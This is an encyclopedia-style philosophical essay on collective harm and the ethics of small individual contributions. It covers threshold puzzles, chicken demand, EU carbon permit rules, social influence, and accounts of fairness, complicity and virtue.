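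But vagueness may not help the torturers much. Suppose that real pain begins somewhere between the 200th and 300th switch, and that no fact settles exactly where. Wherever we draw the line within that range, some switch crosses it. A torturer who gives equal weight to every possible position of the line should treat his switch as having a 1 in 100 chance of crossing it. He can object that this isn't a real chance, since there is no hidden fact for him to be uncertain about. But it would be odd if that gave him a better excuse than a torturer who was uncertain about a sharp boundary would have.

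### Moving down the staircase

Barnett argues, without relying on heaps or pain reports, that a single drop of water can change how much someone suffers. In his example, 10,000 thirsty travellers stand on a staircase of 10,000 steps, one on each step. Each step has a canteen, which holds one drop on the first step, two on the second and so on up to 10,000 drops, or a full pint, at the top. Before anyone drinks, the traveller on the bottom step suggests that she go to the top and everyone else move down one. She would gain 9,999 drops and each of the others would lose one. If one drop never matters, nobody would suffer more and she would suffer much less. But there would still be one traveller on each step, and if they all feel thirst in the same way, swapping places can't reduce their total suffering.

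Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, make the problem worse with only three people. They assume, for simplicity, that one drop makes no difference to anyone's suffering but two drops do. The drops could be shared out like this:

| Arrangement | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 1 |

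Between the first arrangement and the second, Ann gains two drops while Ben and Cal lose one each, so the second contains less suffering. By the same reasoning, the third contains less than the second, because Ben gains two drops, and the first contains less than the third, because Cal gains two. Each arrangement would therefore contain less suffering than the one before it, in a circle.

Someone could reply that a group's suffering can increase even if no member's does. Carlson and colleagues admit that a committee might become more confused without any member becoming more confused. So they give another argument, which doesn't depend on how a group's suffering relates to its members'. Suppose that 100 drops of water is the smallest amount that makes a difference to one person. Dee has no water and Ed has 99 drops. If we give Dee 100 drops and leave Ed with none, Dee suffers less and Ed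 suffers no more, since he has lost only 99. If we then give Ed 100 drops and leave Dee with one, Ed suffers less and Dee suffers no more. The pair's suffering has apparently fallen twice, although each of them has only one more drop than at the start. If one drop makes no difference to either of them, it is hard to believe that one drop each has helped the pair. The problem remains if the threshold is a vague range instead of exactly 100 drops.

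These arguments are better than Kagan's because they don't require anyone to notice or report anything, but they prove less than Barnett claims. He says that the travellers will suffer more if one person keeps back her pint. Carlson and colleagues point out that he has shown only that some drop between the first and the ten-thousandth makes a difference, and that a given person's drop may not be one that does.

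### How much one torturer adds

If the person can't tell which drops or switches make a difference, Parfit's view and Kagan's give her much the same answer. Suppose the full torture amounts to 1,000 units of pain. If each of the thousand switches adds one unit that nobody notices, each torturer adds one unit. If 20 of the switches add 50 units each and the rest add nothing, each torturer has a 1 in 50 chance of adding 50 units, so the expected effect is again one unit. The two views disagree about a torturer who knows his switch changes nothing the victim feels. Kagan must say that this torturer does no harm, while Parfit can say that the torturer still adds a little pain. The lone torturer in Parfit's example is supposed to be in this position.

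The number of victims matters more. If Kagan is right, each of the thousand Harmless Torturers probably does harm. Suppose each victim feels ten distinct increases in pain over the thousand turns, at points that vary independently between victims. Each button press then has a 1% chance of noticeably hurting any given victim. With a thousand victims, each press hurts ten on average, and the chance that it hurts nobody is about 1 in 23,000.

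With one victim, the expected harm is much smaller. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* uses a version in which a thousand people each turn up the dial on one man's machine by a single notch. If the man is then in agony for an hour, each person's average contribution is about 3.6 seconds of agony. A consequentialist could approve of turning the dial if the person turning it gained something that outweighed those 3.6 seconds. Many people would find this hard to accept, but it follows from how little harm one turn does, whether or not the victim can feel each notch.

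It also doesn't follow that a drop for each of 10,000 people matters as much as a pint for one. Barnett notes that people who aren't utilitarians may give more weight to a large benefit for one person, even if both acts relieve the same total suffering. But the staircase is a problem for them too. They would have to call it an improvement to send one traveller from the bottom to the top, because her large gain would outweigh everyone else's tiny losses, even though there would still be one person on every step.

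### Which harms are like this

A cause that nobody notices can have a noticeable effect. Parfit gives the example of a dose of radiation that the victim never feels but that causes his fatal cancer many years later. Car exhaust can contribute to a definite event, such as a heart attack, but it can also make the air across a city slightly hazier or more irritating, a harm that may grow in steps too small for anyone to detect. Warming from a pleasure drive can likewise cause a death as well as gradually add to the discomfort of hot nights.

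The number of chickens a farm raises is always a whole number, so the objection about chickens is mainly about thresholds. Nefsky herself thinks most cases involving food choices have sharp thresholds, even if nobody knows where they are and they shift from moment to moment. But conditions on the farm can worsen gradually. If a farmer puts one more bird into a shed that holds 20,000, each bird has about 0.005% less space, which no bird will notice. Overfishing could have a sharp threshold or be gradual. Kagan imagines a case where catching one extra fish leaves too few for the population to recover. Parfit imagines fishermen on a lake who each slightly reduce everybody else's catch, and who ruin themselves because each thinks such trivial effects don't count.

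Other effects are small but easy to measure. Parfit considers a commuter who drives to work instead of taking the bus and delays a thousand other people by two seconds each. Hardly anyone would complain about two seconds, but the delays add up to about 33 minutes. If driving saves the commuter ten minutes, the other travellers together lose more than three times what he gains. This comparison holds whether or not pain can get worse without anyone noticing.

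## How one person's choice changes what others do

The estimates for chicken and petrol mostly hold other people's behaviour fixed, except that people buy a little more when the price falls. But others may also do what one person has declined to do, copy her, or react against her. So her choice could have no effect, a larger effect than she expected, or the opposite effect.

### When somebody else steps in

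The shopper's reasoning about small chances doesn't help in a case of pre-emption, such as that of George, the chemist offered a weapons job. Venkatesh points out that George's case has a threshold, because the research either goes ahead or it doesn't. But if another scientist is certain to take the job if George refuses, his acceptance doesn't make the research any more likely to go ahead.

In real life George could rarely be certain of this. Suppose that he would do 100 units of harm in the job, and that there is an 80% chance of an equally capable rival taking it if he refuses. Refusing then prevents 20 units in expectation. But the rival might be more enthusiastic, as in Bernard Williams's original story. If the rival would do 110 units of harm, refusing prevents only 12 units, and once the chance of the rival accepting exceeds about 91%, refusing increases the expected harm. Venkatesh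 notes that such possibilities could cancel out, leaving George's expected effect at zero. So George can use expected value to decide, but the result may not support people who condemn weapons research.

Venkatesh finds the same pattern in the political theorist Iris Marion Young's account of the clothing industry. Small factories in poor countries compete for orders from exporters, who depend on large multinational companies. If a factory owner spends more on wages and safety, a harsher competitor can undercut him and take the order. Every owner can therefore truthfully say that treating his own workers better would not reduce total mistreatment. A minimum wage that bound all of them, however, might reduce it a great deal. Venkatesh suggests that consequentialists may need to seek a political and collective solution, as Young did.

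### A fixed number of permits

The European Union's emissions trading system makes power companies, heavy industry and airlines hand over a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Suppose that the number of permits is fixed and a household uses less electricity:

1. Its power company burns less coal and emits one tonne less.
2. The company needs one permit fewer, so the price of permits falls very slightly.
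3. A cement works buys the spare permit and emits an extra tonne.

Under a fixed cap, one person's saving leaves total emissions unchanged. This is usually called the waterbed effect because, as the campaign group Sandbag (2016) explains, squeezing a waterbed in one place makes it bulge in another. When someone gives up chicken, only part of the saving is lost, since other customers eat perhaps a quarter of what she would have eaten.

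It does so only for emissions under the cap, and the Sunday driver's petrol is mostly not covered by one. The EU plans to start a second system for buildings and road transport in 2028, in which fuel distributors will need the permits. According to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch*, the authorities will be able to release 40 million extra permits, double the number first planned, if the price rises above €45 a tonne in 2020 prices. A driver who stays at home would make the price very slightly less likely to rise that high. Like Kagan's chicken buyer, she would have a tiny chance of making a very large difference, in her case by preventing the release of the extra permits.

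The waterbed effect also depends on somebody eventually using every permit. Sandbag estimated in 2016 that firms would use only 2–8% of the permits freed by extra climate action in the short term. Nearly all the rest would join a large surplus and end up in a reserve due to open in 2019. But as long as those permits could leave the reserve, the household might only have postponed the emissions.

A later reform changed this. When too many permits are in circulation, the reserve takes in some that governments would otherwise have auctioned. The reform added automatic cancellation to stop the surplus from ever returning to the market, Clean Energy Wire reports. Permits in the reserve above a certain number become invalid, and 3.2 billion had done so by the end of 2024, according to WAM's *EU reinforces stability, predictability of its carbon market* (2026). In slides published by the Finnish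 public fund Sitra (2019), the economist Grischa Perino calls the waterbed "partially & temporarily" punctured. Bruninx and Ovaere explain that anything that changes the demand for permits can now also change total emissions.

The longer the surplus of permits lasts, the more of the household's one-tonne saving remains a cut in total emissions. Suppose the reserve takes in 24% of the surplus each year and is already full, so every further permit it absorbs becomes invalid. If the surplus lasts one more year, 24% of the freed permit becomes invalid and some firm eventually uses the rest. If it lasts five years, only 0.76⁵, or about 25%, of the permit is left to use, so the household has cut total emissions by about three-quarters of a tonne.

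The rule has the opposite effect on the environmentalists Venkatesh mentions, who buy permits to retire them. Retiring a permit shrinks the surplus, so the reserve cancels fewer permits.

| Act | Fixed number of permits | Surplus lasts 1 year | Surplus lasts 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A household saves electricity that would have emitted 1 tonne | 0 tonnes | 0.24 tonnes | 0.75 tonnes |
| A campaigner buys one permit and retires it | 1 tonne | 0.76 tonnes | 0.25 tonnes |

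These figures don't account for how firms respond to expectations. If firms learn that a government will close its coal plants in ten years, they can expect permits to be cheaper then, so they have less reason to save permits now. They use more of them now, the surplus shrinks, and the reserve cancels fewer permits. A promise to cut emissions later can therefore increase total emissions. This effect is unlikely to matter for one household's private resolution, because traders won't know about it, but it could matter for a national plan.

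The rules also keep changing. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed to stop invalidating permits. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* reports a provisional deal in October to keep invalidating them, but only when the reserve holds more than 700 million, instead of 400 million. If the reserve starts with 400 million, the next 300 million permits it takes in will stay valid, and firms may be able to use them in a later shortage. A household that saves electricity while the reserve is taking in those permits can't know whether the tonne of CO2 it avoids will stay out of the air. Its saving may also have an indirect effect, because cheap permits make it easier for governments to agree on a lower cap.

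Venkatesh describes another way that one person's cut in emissions could have no effect, even without a cap. If people are eventually going to burn all the fossil fuel in the ground, one person who burns less only leaves more for others. He thinks individual emissions can still do some harm despite this and the permit system, because some fuel may stay in the ground, many emissions need no permit, and slower warming may do less damage. He concludes that cutting one's own emissions by a tonne probably cuts the world's by less than a tonne. Broome put the expected harm of an SUV drive at $1, and Venkatesh thinks the true figure is even lower. If the harm is that small, a consequentialist may have to approve of the drive, even if it would be best for everybody to drive less.

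### Copying the neighbours

One person's choice can also have a larger effect by leading others to do the same. Suppose that each person who gives up meat leads an average of 0.2 others to give it up, each of whom leads another 0.2, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + ... = 1.25 people. In general, if each person brings in r others and r is less than one, the multiplier is 1/(1 − r). For chicken, a multiplier of 1.25 would raise the effect of each bird given up from 0.76 of a chicken to 0.95, nearly making up for what other customers eat when the price falls. But the multiplier makes no difference when a fixed cap completely cancels each person's saving, because there is no effect to multiply.

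It is hard to measure r because neighbours resemble each other. A street may have many solar panels simply because its residents are rich, its roofs get plenty of sun, or a good salesman visited. In a 2012 study of California, the economists Bryan Bollinger and Kenneth Gillingham dealt with this by using the delay between a household's decision to buy panels and their installation, since passers-by can't see the panels until they are installed. They found that one more installation in an average zip code raised the probability of another household there adopting solar by 0.78 percentage points.

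Solar panels are visible from the street for decades, but few people notice when a stranger doesn't eat meat. The psychologists Gregg Sparkman and Gregory Walton tested whether telling people that more people were cutting back on meat would influence what they ordered. In an experiment published in 2017, customers queuing at a university café read one of two messages. One said that 30% of Americans try to limit how much meat they eat, and the other said that 30% had started trying in the last five years. Of the customers who read about the change, 34% ordered a lunch without meat, compared with 17% of those who read the other message.

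That is a large effect for one sentence, and later British research didn't find that similar messages reduced how much meat people reported eating. Researchers are also more likely to publish studies of interventions that work. A 2026 analysis that allowed for this found that, on average, attempts to change household behaviour without financial incentives are unlikely to bring material climate benefits. Even if the café result is right, it shows how a message affected people who were about to order, and one more vegetarian changes the national percentage far too little to alter that message.

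A person's own behaviour may influence others more when that person is trying to persuade them. Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues studied a campaign to sell solar panels in Connecticut towns, where local volunteers encouraged their neighbours to sign up. They reported in 2018 that volunteers who had installed panels through the campaign recruited about 63% more households than volunteers who hadn't. The volunteers weren't randomly assigned to install panels, so the keenest recruiters may also have been the most likely to buy them. But experiments by Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber also suggest that advocates' behaviour affects how persuasive they are. Participants read about climate researchers whose carbon footprints varied. They found researchers with large footprints less credible, and were less inclined to save energy or support the policies those researchers recommended.

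A climate scientist who gives a hundred public lectures has a stronger reason to fly less than an accountant who never mentions the subject. If the scientist's habits make her slightly more persuasive to thousands of listeners, that could easily matter more than the tonne of emissions she saves by skipping a flight. For the accountant, most of the benefit probably comes from the emissions saved directly.

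### Sunday driving and the law

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks focusing on their own emissions distracts people from their real duty, which is to get governments to act. "It is better to enjoy your Sunday driving while working to change the law," he writes. *Is It All For Nothing?*, a paper on individual environmental and political action, quotes this passage and similar ones by other philosophers. Budolfson says people must favour effective climate policy but needn't cut their own emissions. Broome says only governments can achieve reductions on the necessary scale.

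The paper replies that if futility removes the duty to drive less, it also removes the duty to campaign, because one person's political action is typically as futile as one person's environmental action. This is a good reply to anyone who excuses the drive only because it will almost certainly change nothing, since the same is true of a letter to a politician.

This argument is less effective against someone who compares expected effects. Suppose an afternoon's campaigning has a 1 in 10 million chance of tipping the vote on a law that would cut emissions by 100 million tonnes. Its expected effect is a cut of 10 tonnes, as much as giving up about 555 pleasure drives of 18 kg each. If the chance is 1 in 10 billion, the expected cut is only 10 kg, less than giving up one drive would save. Nobody knows figures like these precisely. But the comparison is easy under a fixed cap on emissions, because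 saving electricity does nothing for the climate, while campaigning for fewer permits might help.

Most people could take both small and large measures, unless taking one makes them less willing to take the other. The best-known evidence that small measures get in the way of large ones comes from six psychology experiments published in 2019. The researchers told people about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and about a "nudge", which would put households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. When participants could only accept or reject the tax, 70% accepted it. When they could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, only 55% chose the tax, alone or with the nudge.

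A larger repeat with 800 people found smaller falls in support for the tax, from 72% to 63%, and from 46% to 38% when the description stressed how much the tax would cost. Neither fall was statistically significant. In the next experiment, the green nudge cut support from 45% to 26%, while a nudge about retirement savings left it at 44%, so people weren't just reluctant to choose two policies at once. Among former students of a public policy school, many of whom had worked on policy, 76% supported the tax if the researchers asked about it first, and 59% if they asked about the nudge first. In the last experiment, support was 60% among people who considered the nudge first, but 72% if they also learned how little the nudge would achieve.

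These participants were choosing between government policies and had not given anything up themselves. Many seem to have treated the painless policy as a substitute for the painful one. Two other experiments come closer to testing Sinnott-Armstrong's worry. In one, reminding people of energy they had already saved lowered their support for government action on climate change. In the other, with 1,985 Americans, buying green products made people more inclined towards other green consumption but less supportive of climate policy.

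Studies that look at more kinds of behaviour, or follow people for longer, mostly find no such trade-off. An analysis of 38 experimental studies with 26,613 participants in total found strong evidence that encouraging one green behaviour has no effect on others, and weaker evidence that it has no effect on people's intentions. In an experiment with 1,586 people, planning individual climate actions strengthened intentions to take other individual actions, and planning collective actions strengthened intentions to take other collective ones. Planning one type did not strengthen intentions to take the other.

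*Do personal climate actions crowd out collective action and policy support?* used four annual surveys of 2,778 Australians between 2021 and 2024. Within any one year, people who did more for the climate at home also took more collective action and supported stronger policies, but this could be because some people care more about the climate than others. The researchers therefore also compared each person with their own usual behavior. They found little evidence that people who did more at home than usual in one year did either more or less politically than usual the next.

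The two kinds of result are compatible, because an effect that lasts ten minutes will show up in a survey experiment but not in surveys taken a year apart. Such an effect could still matter if it occurs while people are voting, or if a government offers voters a green nudge and a carbon tax as alternatives. But a cyclist has little reason to think that commuting by bike will gradually turn her against the tax or make her an activist.

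### What if it makes things worse?

Most critics of the expected-value argument say that one person's choice will probably do nothing. The philosopher Nath (2021) argues instead, in *Individual Responsibility, Large-Scale Harms, and Radical Uncertainty*, that in the rare case where one person's giving up meat makes a difference, we can't tell whether it is more likely to reduce animal suffering or increase it.

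She imagines a man called Adam, whose decision not to eat meat pushes demand below a threshold. In one version, American producers respond by looking for customers abroad, and exports grow so fast that they raise more animals than before. In another, production falls at first, but the news alarms patriotic meat-eaters, who start a successful campaign to eat meat at every meal. In a third, the big producers had been about to adopt more humane methods but cancel the plan because they lose income. Fewer animals then live on the farms, but they suffer more in total.

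Nath thinks vegetarians face radical uncertainty about whether their choice will do good or harm, because they have real evidence on both sides and no sound way to weigh it. Nath compares them to someone who is desperately ill, probably with either a new virus or flu, and can't get a test. An experimental drug may save this person if they have the virus and may kill them if they don't. By contrast, the mere possibility of a bad result wouldn't matter much. If you help a frail woman across a busy road in freezing weather, a drunk driver might kill her, but you know enough about roads and old age to think that helping is much more likely to do good.

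Her best example of a real backfire is tobacco. As smoking declined in rich countries, cigarette companies marketed aggressively in poorer ones, with help from American trade negotiators, and world consumption rose. She also mentions the fast-food chain Chick-fil-A, which had record sales in 2012 when customers rallied to it during a boycott over its chief executive's opposition to same-sex marriage. The American government sometimes buys surplus meat, including $40 million worth of chicken in 2011, and might try to sell such surpluses abroad. She cites a historian's view that the vast majority of American boycotts have failed.

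Several of these examples don't prove enough to support Nath's argument. A failed boycott usually leaves things as they were rather than making them worse. The chicken purchase was worth well under 1% of annual American production. Tobacco companies had good reasons to expand in countries with growing populations and incomes whether or not Americans were giving up cigarettes, so the timing doesn't show that the decline in American smoking caused the expansion. Nath herself raises this objection to Singer's argument that British farming reforms failed because demand for meat hadn't fallen. She says his evidence shows correlation, not causation.

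Nath considers the reply that lower demand normally reduces production. She answers that abstract reasoning about markets isn't enough, because politics, trade and public backlash also affect production. But defenders of vegetarianism can also cite the economists' rough figure of 0.76 for chicken, which is below one partly because of ordinary exports. For production to rise overall, foreign buyers would have to take more meat than Americans stopped eating. That could happen only if producers had overlooked a profitable market until demand at home fell.

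Suppose a shift away from chicken has a 10% chance of backfiring and a 90% chance of having its usual effect, which is 0.76 fewer chickens for each one given up. Giving up a chicken would then be harmful in expectation only if a backfire added more than about 6.8 chickens for each one given up. If the chance of backfiring were 30%, the threshold would be about 1.8. Nath could reply that we have no basis for choosing 10% or 30%. But her comparison with the drug requires the two possibilities to be roughly balanced, and a few striking cases don't show that they are.

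The humane-reform case is harder to dismiss because the numbers are closer. If vegetarians reduce the number of chickens by 1%, they prevent about 1% of the suffering. A reform that made each bird's life 10% less bad would prevent ten times as much. So the vegetarians would do more harm than good if they made such a reform more than about 10 percentage points less likely. Singer expects them to make reform more likely, because he thinks the industry won't reform until demand falls. Nath points out that American support for humane farming has risen while meat consumption stayed roughly steady, and that McDonald's may have made its commitments because of rivals like Chipotle, which sell humanely sourced meat to meat eaters. Neither has evidence of how falling demand affects the chance of reform.

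Nath's other worry is about what people could have done instead. For example, Adam buys a hybrid car, can no longer afford free-range eggs, and goes back to eggs from caged hens. This worry is a good reason to compare ways of doing good before spending a lot of money or time on one, but a weaker reason to keep eating chicken, since beans cost less and take no time away from campaigning.

Political action has the same problem. One of Nath's examples is a 2010 American government initiative against minerals that fund armed groups. Activists had urged it, and some accounts blame it for making life worse for many people in Congo. Her argument applies to any choice justified by its distant results, though she says that it won't defeat the case for every such choice and that better evidence could settle many of them. She exempts people who refuse to buy meat for other reasons, such as the symbolic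 value of protesting an unjust practice.

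## Reasons to act that do not depend on making a difference

Even if Budolfson is right about the market, and buying one chicken has no expected effect on any bird, a shopper may still have a reason not to buy it. Philosophers have proposed several such reasons. A good account has to explain why she should avoid buying the chicken, rather than show equal concern in some other way, such as writing an angry letter to the farm.

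### One of a set of acts

Parfit proposed that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He was thinking of cases like the Harmless Torturers, in which no single act seems to make anyone's pain worse. If we extend the principle to animals, the shopper's purchase can be wrong because it is one of millions that together lead farms to raise billions of birds in terrible conditions.

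She can object that if her purchase makes no difference, perhaps the harmful set consists of all the purchases except hers. Parfit answered that a group harms someone only if it is the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither could have saved him by holding fire alone, but they could have saved him if both had held fire, so they killed him together. The group has to be the smallest because otherwise we could add a passer-by to it.

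This rule works less well for a farm. Suppose a farm sells 1,000 chickens a week to 1,000 customers, and would close if it sold fewer than 900. The smallest group that could close it by not buying has 101 members, but any 101 customers would do, so each customer can claim to be among the other 899. We could reply that it is enough to belong to at least one such group, as every customer does. But this reply requires a definite smallest number. In the Drops of Water, one pint never seems to affect how the thirsty men feel, so it seems we could always remove one more person from the group, and no group would be the smallest. Nefsky reports that Parfit later admitted his rules for picking out the group excluded the acts he wanted to capture.

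The philosophers Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren explain participation without looking for a smallest group. On their account, a person takes part in causing an outcome if she adds to some underlying quantity, and that quantity causes the outcome because enough other people add to it too. Here the quantity is the number of chickens sold. The shopper adds one, millions of other people add more, and farms raise birds to meet the total, so she takes part in causing the outcome.

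That settles which set she is in, but Nefsky doubts that being in it gives her a reason to act. Nefsky imagines two starving hikers near a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. Suppose somebody has put in $10, enough for two bars, and only one more dollar is available. Whoever adds that dollar adds to the money that feeds the hikers, but wastes it, because it can't buy a third bar. A defender could say that taking part matters only when the contribution might be useful. But then the reason to contribute depends on that possible usefulness, and Nefsky thinks an explanation should start there.

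### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, distinguishes causal contributions that make progress towards an outcome from those that are superfluous. She thinks an act can make progress, and so help, even if the outcome would be the same without it. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, sets out her test. Suppose that an act of a certain type could be part of what causes an outcome. The act could help to bring the outcome about if and only if, when the person acts, it is possible that the outcome will fail to come about due, at least in part, to a lack of acts of that type. This contains three conditions:

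1. It is possible that the outcome will occur.
2. It is possible that the outcome will fail to occur.
3. It is possible that it will fail to occur at least partly because there have not been enough acts of that type.

For the shopper, the outcome might be a large fall in the number of chickens on factory farms. That may or may not happen, and if it doesn't, part of the reason may be that too few people stopped buying chicken. So she could help by not buying it.

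By this test, however, another contribution doesn't help once enough people have already acted. Fanciullo repeats Nefsky's example of a driver who sees that someone has paid a parking meter until six o'clock, when parking becomes free, but puts in more money anyway. A police officer later sees a time after six on the meter and doesn't give her a ticket. Her coins are part of what caused this, but they didn't help, because she was never going to get a ticket for lack of money in the meter.

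The same test applies to a boycott. Suppose a supermarket promises to drop a farm's chickens if 10,000 customers sign a pledge, and 12,000 have signed. Another signature can't help if the supermarket has irrevocably cancelled the contract, but it could help if customers can still withdraw until Friday, since more than 2,000 might change their minds. The test is whether a signature could still help at the time of signing, even if it turns out to be unnecessary.

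An act also can't help if success is impossible. Freiman (2024) imagines a town that could prevent a flood if enough people helped build a levee, but far too few are doing so. He thinks one more person's work would be futile, however worthy the project. Nefsky's first condition gives the same result if there is no chance that more people will come.

Fanciullo objects that the test also counts acts that seem pointless. Suppose you have a pint of water for the thirsty men, and a machine will add either 9,999 pints to the cart or none. Whether the men get relief seems to depend entirely on the machine, but the test still counts adding your pint, because they may go without relief partly because of a lack of water. Nefsky could reply that her third condition is about a lack of acts, and machines don't act. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 machines with a pint each, each as likely to contribute as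 a person. It would be odd if your pint could help alongside other people but not if machines took their place. And if the other people didn't intend to give any water but might slip and spill it into the cart, their spills would count as acts, and you would again have a reason to contribute.

Nefsky could accept that a pint might help in all these cases, since your pint will be part of what the men drink if the single machine does release its water. But this makes more pressing an objection from *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* (Barrett and Raskoff 2023), which points out that helping ordinarily means making a difference. If Nefsky uses "help" in a special sense, she needs to explain why people have reason to help in that sense.

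According to Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, Nefsky thinks the strength of a reason to help depends on how serious the outcome is, how large a causal contribution the act could make, and how far the outcome is still undecided. Asker argues that the last two are small for a meat purchase, because new laws or alternative foods may do more for animals than consumers can, and enough people are unlikely to give up meat soon. The shopper then has only a small chance of making a small contribution, which gives a reason that is easily outweighed. Nefsky made much the same criticism of appeals to expected effects. If she replied that helping always gives a strong reason, Kagan could say the same of any chance of making a difference.

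### Complicity

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which more than a thousand bombers killed about 25,000 people. The fires would have been about as deadly if any one crew had not flown. Kutz argues that each airman is nevertheless accountable for what the crews did together because he intentionally took part in it, which for Kutz means intending to do his part in a joint project.

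A shopper who buys chicken isn't much like an airman, because she intends only to make dinner and has no joint project with other buyers. Kutz recognises that many harms are "unstructured" in this way. Nefsky suggests extending his view to say that people who give up chicken to reduce suffering do have a joint project, which the shopper could join. But if her giving up chicken would be useless to that project, it is hard to see how doing so could be her part in it.

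A person can also be accountable in Kutz's sense without having done wrong. In an example of Kutz's that Nefsky describes, two friends are having a picnic. While one fetches the drinks, the other puts the blanket on a flower bed and ruins the flowers. The first friend did nothing wrong, but may still owe the gardener an apology because it was his picnic too. The airman is in a worse position, since he knows in advance what the raid will do. The shopper also knows how farms treat chickens, but on Kutz's account her knowledge matters only if she shares a project with the farmers.

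Some definitions of complicity don't require a shared intention. *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (Katz, 2023) uses one from Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, under which a person is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to someone else's wrongdoing and knows, or should know, that she is doing so. Katz argues that she can contribute without making a difference. In his example, 10,000 strangers throw rocks that all hit a man at once, when ten would have been enough to kill him. Katz thinks each thrower contributed to the death and acted wrongly, even though no single rock was necessary.

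Katz supports this with a test that counts an act as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough for the outcome. If a motion needs three votes and Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee all vote for it, it would pass without Ann's vote. But the votes of Ann, Ben and Cal are enough to pass it, and Ann's vote is a necessary part of that set. Likewise, for the farm that needs 900 sales to stay open, the shopper's purchase is a necessary part of any set of exactly 900 purchases that includes it.

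*Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions*, a 2015 blog post, accepts a similar claim about votes for a party that wins easily, but doubts that such contributions matter morally. Katz himself admits that a shopper contributes very little to a large company's wrongdoing. He doesn't think complicity can show that buying from such companies is usually wrong once we take everything into account.

People often say that the buyer is complicit because buying rewards the farm. Budolfson replies, as before, that a purchase which changes nothing on the farm doesn't add to its profits either. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the wrong lies in giving money to wrongdoers, but under Kutz's principle the airman can be complicit without benefiting anybody. Budolfson objects that broader principles like Kutz's would forbid buying almost anything, since oil companies, for example, commit serious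 abuses and the lorries that deliver nearly everything in a shop run on their fuel. He applies this argument to breakfast cereal in *Consumer Ethics, Food Ethics, and Beyond*.

We could reply that complicity comes in degrees, and that someone who buys chicken is closer to the harm than someone who buys cereal. Budolfson himself develops a version of this idea, in which the more essential harm is to a product, the stronger the reason not to buy it. Barrett and Raskoff object by imagining a device that painlessly takes meat from an animal and instantly repairs its body. Once the device was invented, suffering would no longer be essential to meat, so on Budolfson's view it could become acceptable to buy meat from today's factory farms, even if no farm ever used the device. They conclude that what matters is the suffering farms actually cause, and how much of it people can prevent together.

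### Free riding on vegans

Barrett and Raskoff base their own account on fairness. If one passenger doesn't pay for a train ticket, the train runs anyway, but most people think he has treated the other passengers unfairly. They argue that a meat eater does something similar:

1. Vegans together produce an important good, a large reduction in animal suffering.
2. Someone who values this but eats meat leaves others to produce it and makes an exception of herself.
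3. It is wrong to free ride in this way, even if one more contribution would make no difference.
4. A person can't escape a duty by being callous, so the same duty applies to people who don't care about animals.

The fourth step is necessary because a passenger benefits from the train, whereas the main beneficiaries of veganism are animals.

Budolfson denies that there is successful cooperation here to free ride on, but Barrett and Raskoff argue that vegans partly succeed long before everybody joins them. They cite a 2018 Gallup poll in which about 3% of Americans called themselves vegan. Suppose that means ten million people who would otherwise each eat 25 chickens a year. If farms raise 0.76 fewer birds for each chicken not eaten, as estimated, these vegans prevent farms from raising about 190 million birds a year, or 19 million if only a tenth of them keep to the diet. A group too small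 to make any difference would not create a duty to join.

In *Ethical Consumption*, Hassoun defends a broader duty to buy ethically. She discusses the Kimberley Process, which certifies that diamonds haven't funded wars. Where no law or other coercive system solves a problem like this, she argues, affluent people must buy ethically as long as they can make a real difference together, even if none of them can alone. Freiman's levee example raises a difficulty for this view. The townspeople can stop the flood together, but that gives nobody much reason to carry sandbags alone. Hassoun thinks hope can help people trust one another enough to act. Such hope is reasonable when the number of helpers is uncertain, but not when someone knows that the others won't come.

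Nefsky makes a more basic objection to the argument from fairness. Six people can push a car up a hill, but eight are present. If two sit down, the others must push harder, which is unfair. Now suppose one of the eight has the strength of a two-year-old, and his pushing would neither speed up the car nor make anyone's work easier. Fairness may require him to do something useful, but pushing isn't a share of the work. If abstaining from chicken is equally useless, it isn't a share of the work either. And if the point is only that the shopper should give something up because vegans have, she could do that by buying the chicken and throwing it away.

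Small is unusual because everyone else is strong. If it took a thousand people as weak as Small to move a car, it would seem fair to expect each of them to push. Nefsky agrees, but thinks this is because each push would help in her sense. So she would explain the shopper's duty by first showing that abstaining helps, whereas Barrett and Raskoff think the group's success and the wrongness of free riding are enough to explain it.

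This disagreement matters most when a movement is just starting. Nefsky objects that the first people to act have no reason of fairness to do so, since there is nobody for them to free ride on. Barrett and Raskoff see this as an advantage. They think someone may have other reasons to start a movement, but changing her own diet may not be the best way to do it. Their account is therefore less useful to early vegans than to people who could join the movement now.

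### Virtue and integrity

Other accounts judge the purchase by the kind of person who would make it. A compassionate person who knows how factory-farmed chickens live may not want to eat one, regardless of how the market works. Barrett and Raskoff also mention the virtue of being cooperative, which includes being willing to join morally important projects.

Integrity gives a more personal reason. Bernard Williams used George, the chemist offered a weapons job, to argue that utilitarianism requires people to treat their deepest commitments as just one more preference to weigh. George opposes chemical weapons, so taking the job would go against a conviction that is part of who he is, even if a rival would otherwise do the work. A shopper who campaigns against factory farming has a similar reason not to eat its products, but someone who has never thought about the subject doesn't.

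One objection is that compassion for chickens gives no clear reason to avoid a purchase that does nothing to any chicken. Budolfson imagines a coffee shop that forces its staff to work on Thanksgiving. A customer buys two shots of whisky and a donut, leaves a $20 tip, and loudly curses the managers. Nobody would think he supports the way the shop treats its staff, even though he buys from it. A shopper could similarly buy a chicken and donate to an animal charity. Nefsky also argues that if the reason to pour in a pint in the Drops of Water case is to express concern, holding up a banner would do just as well.

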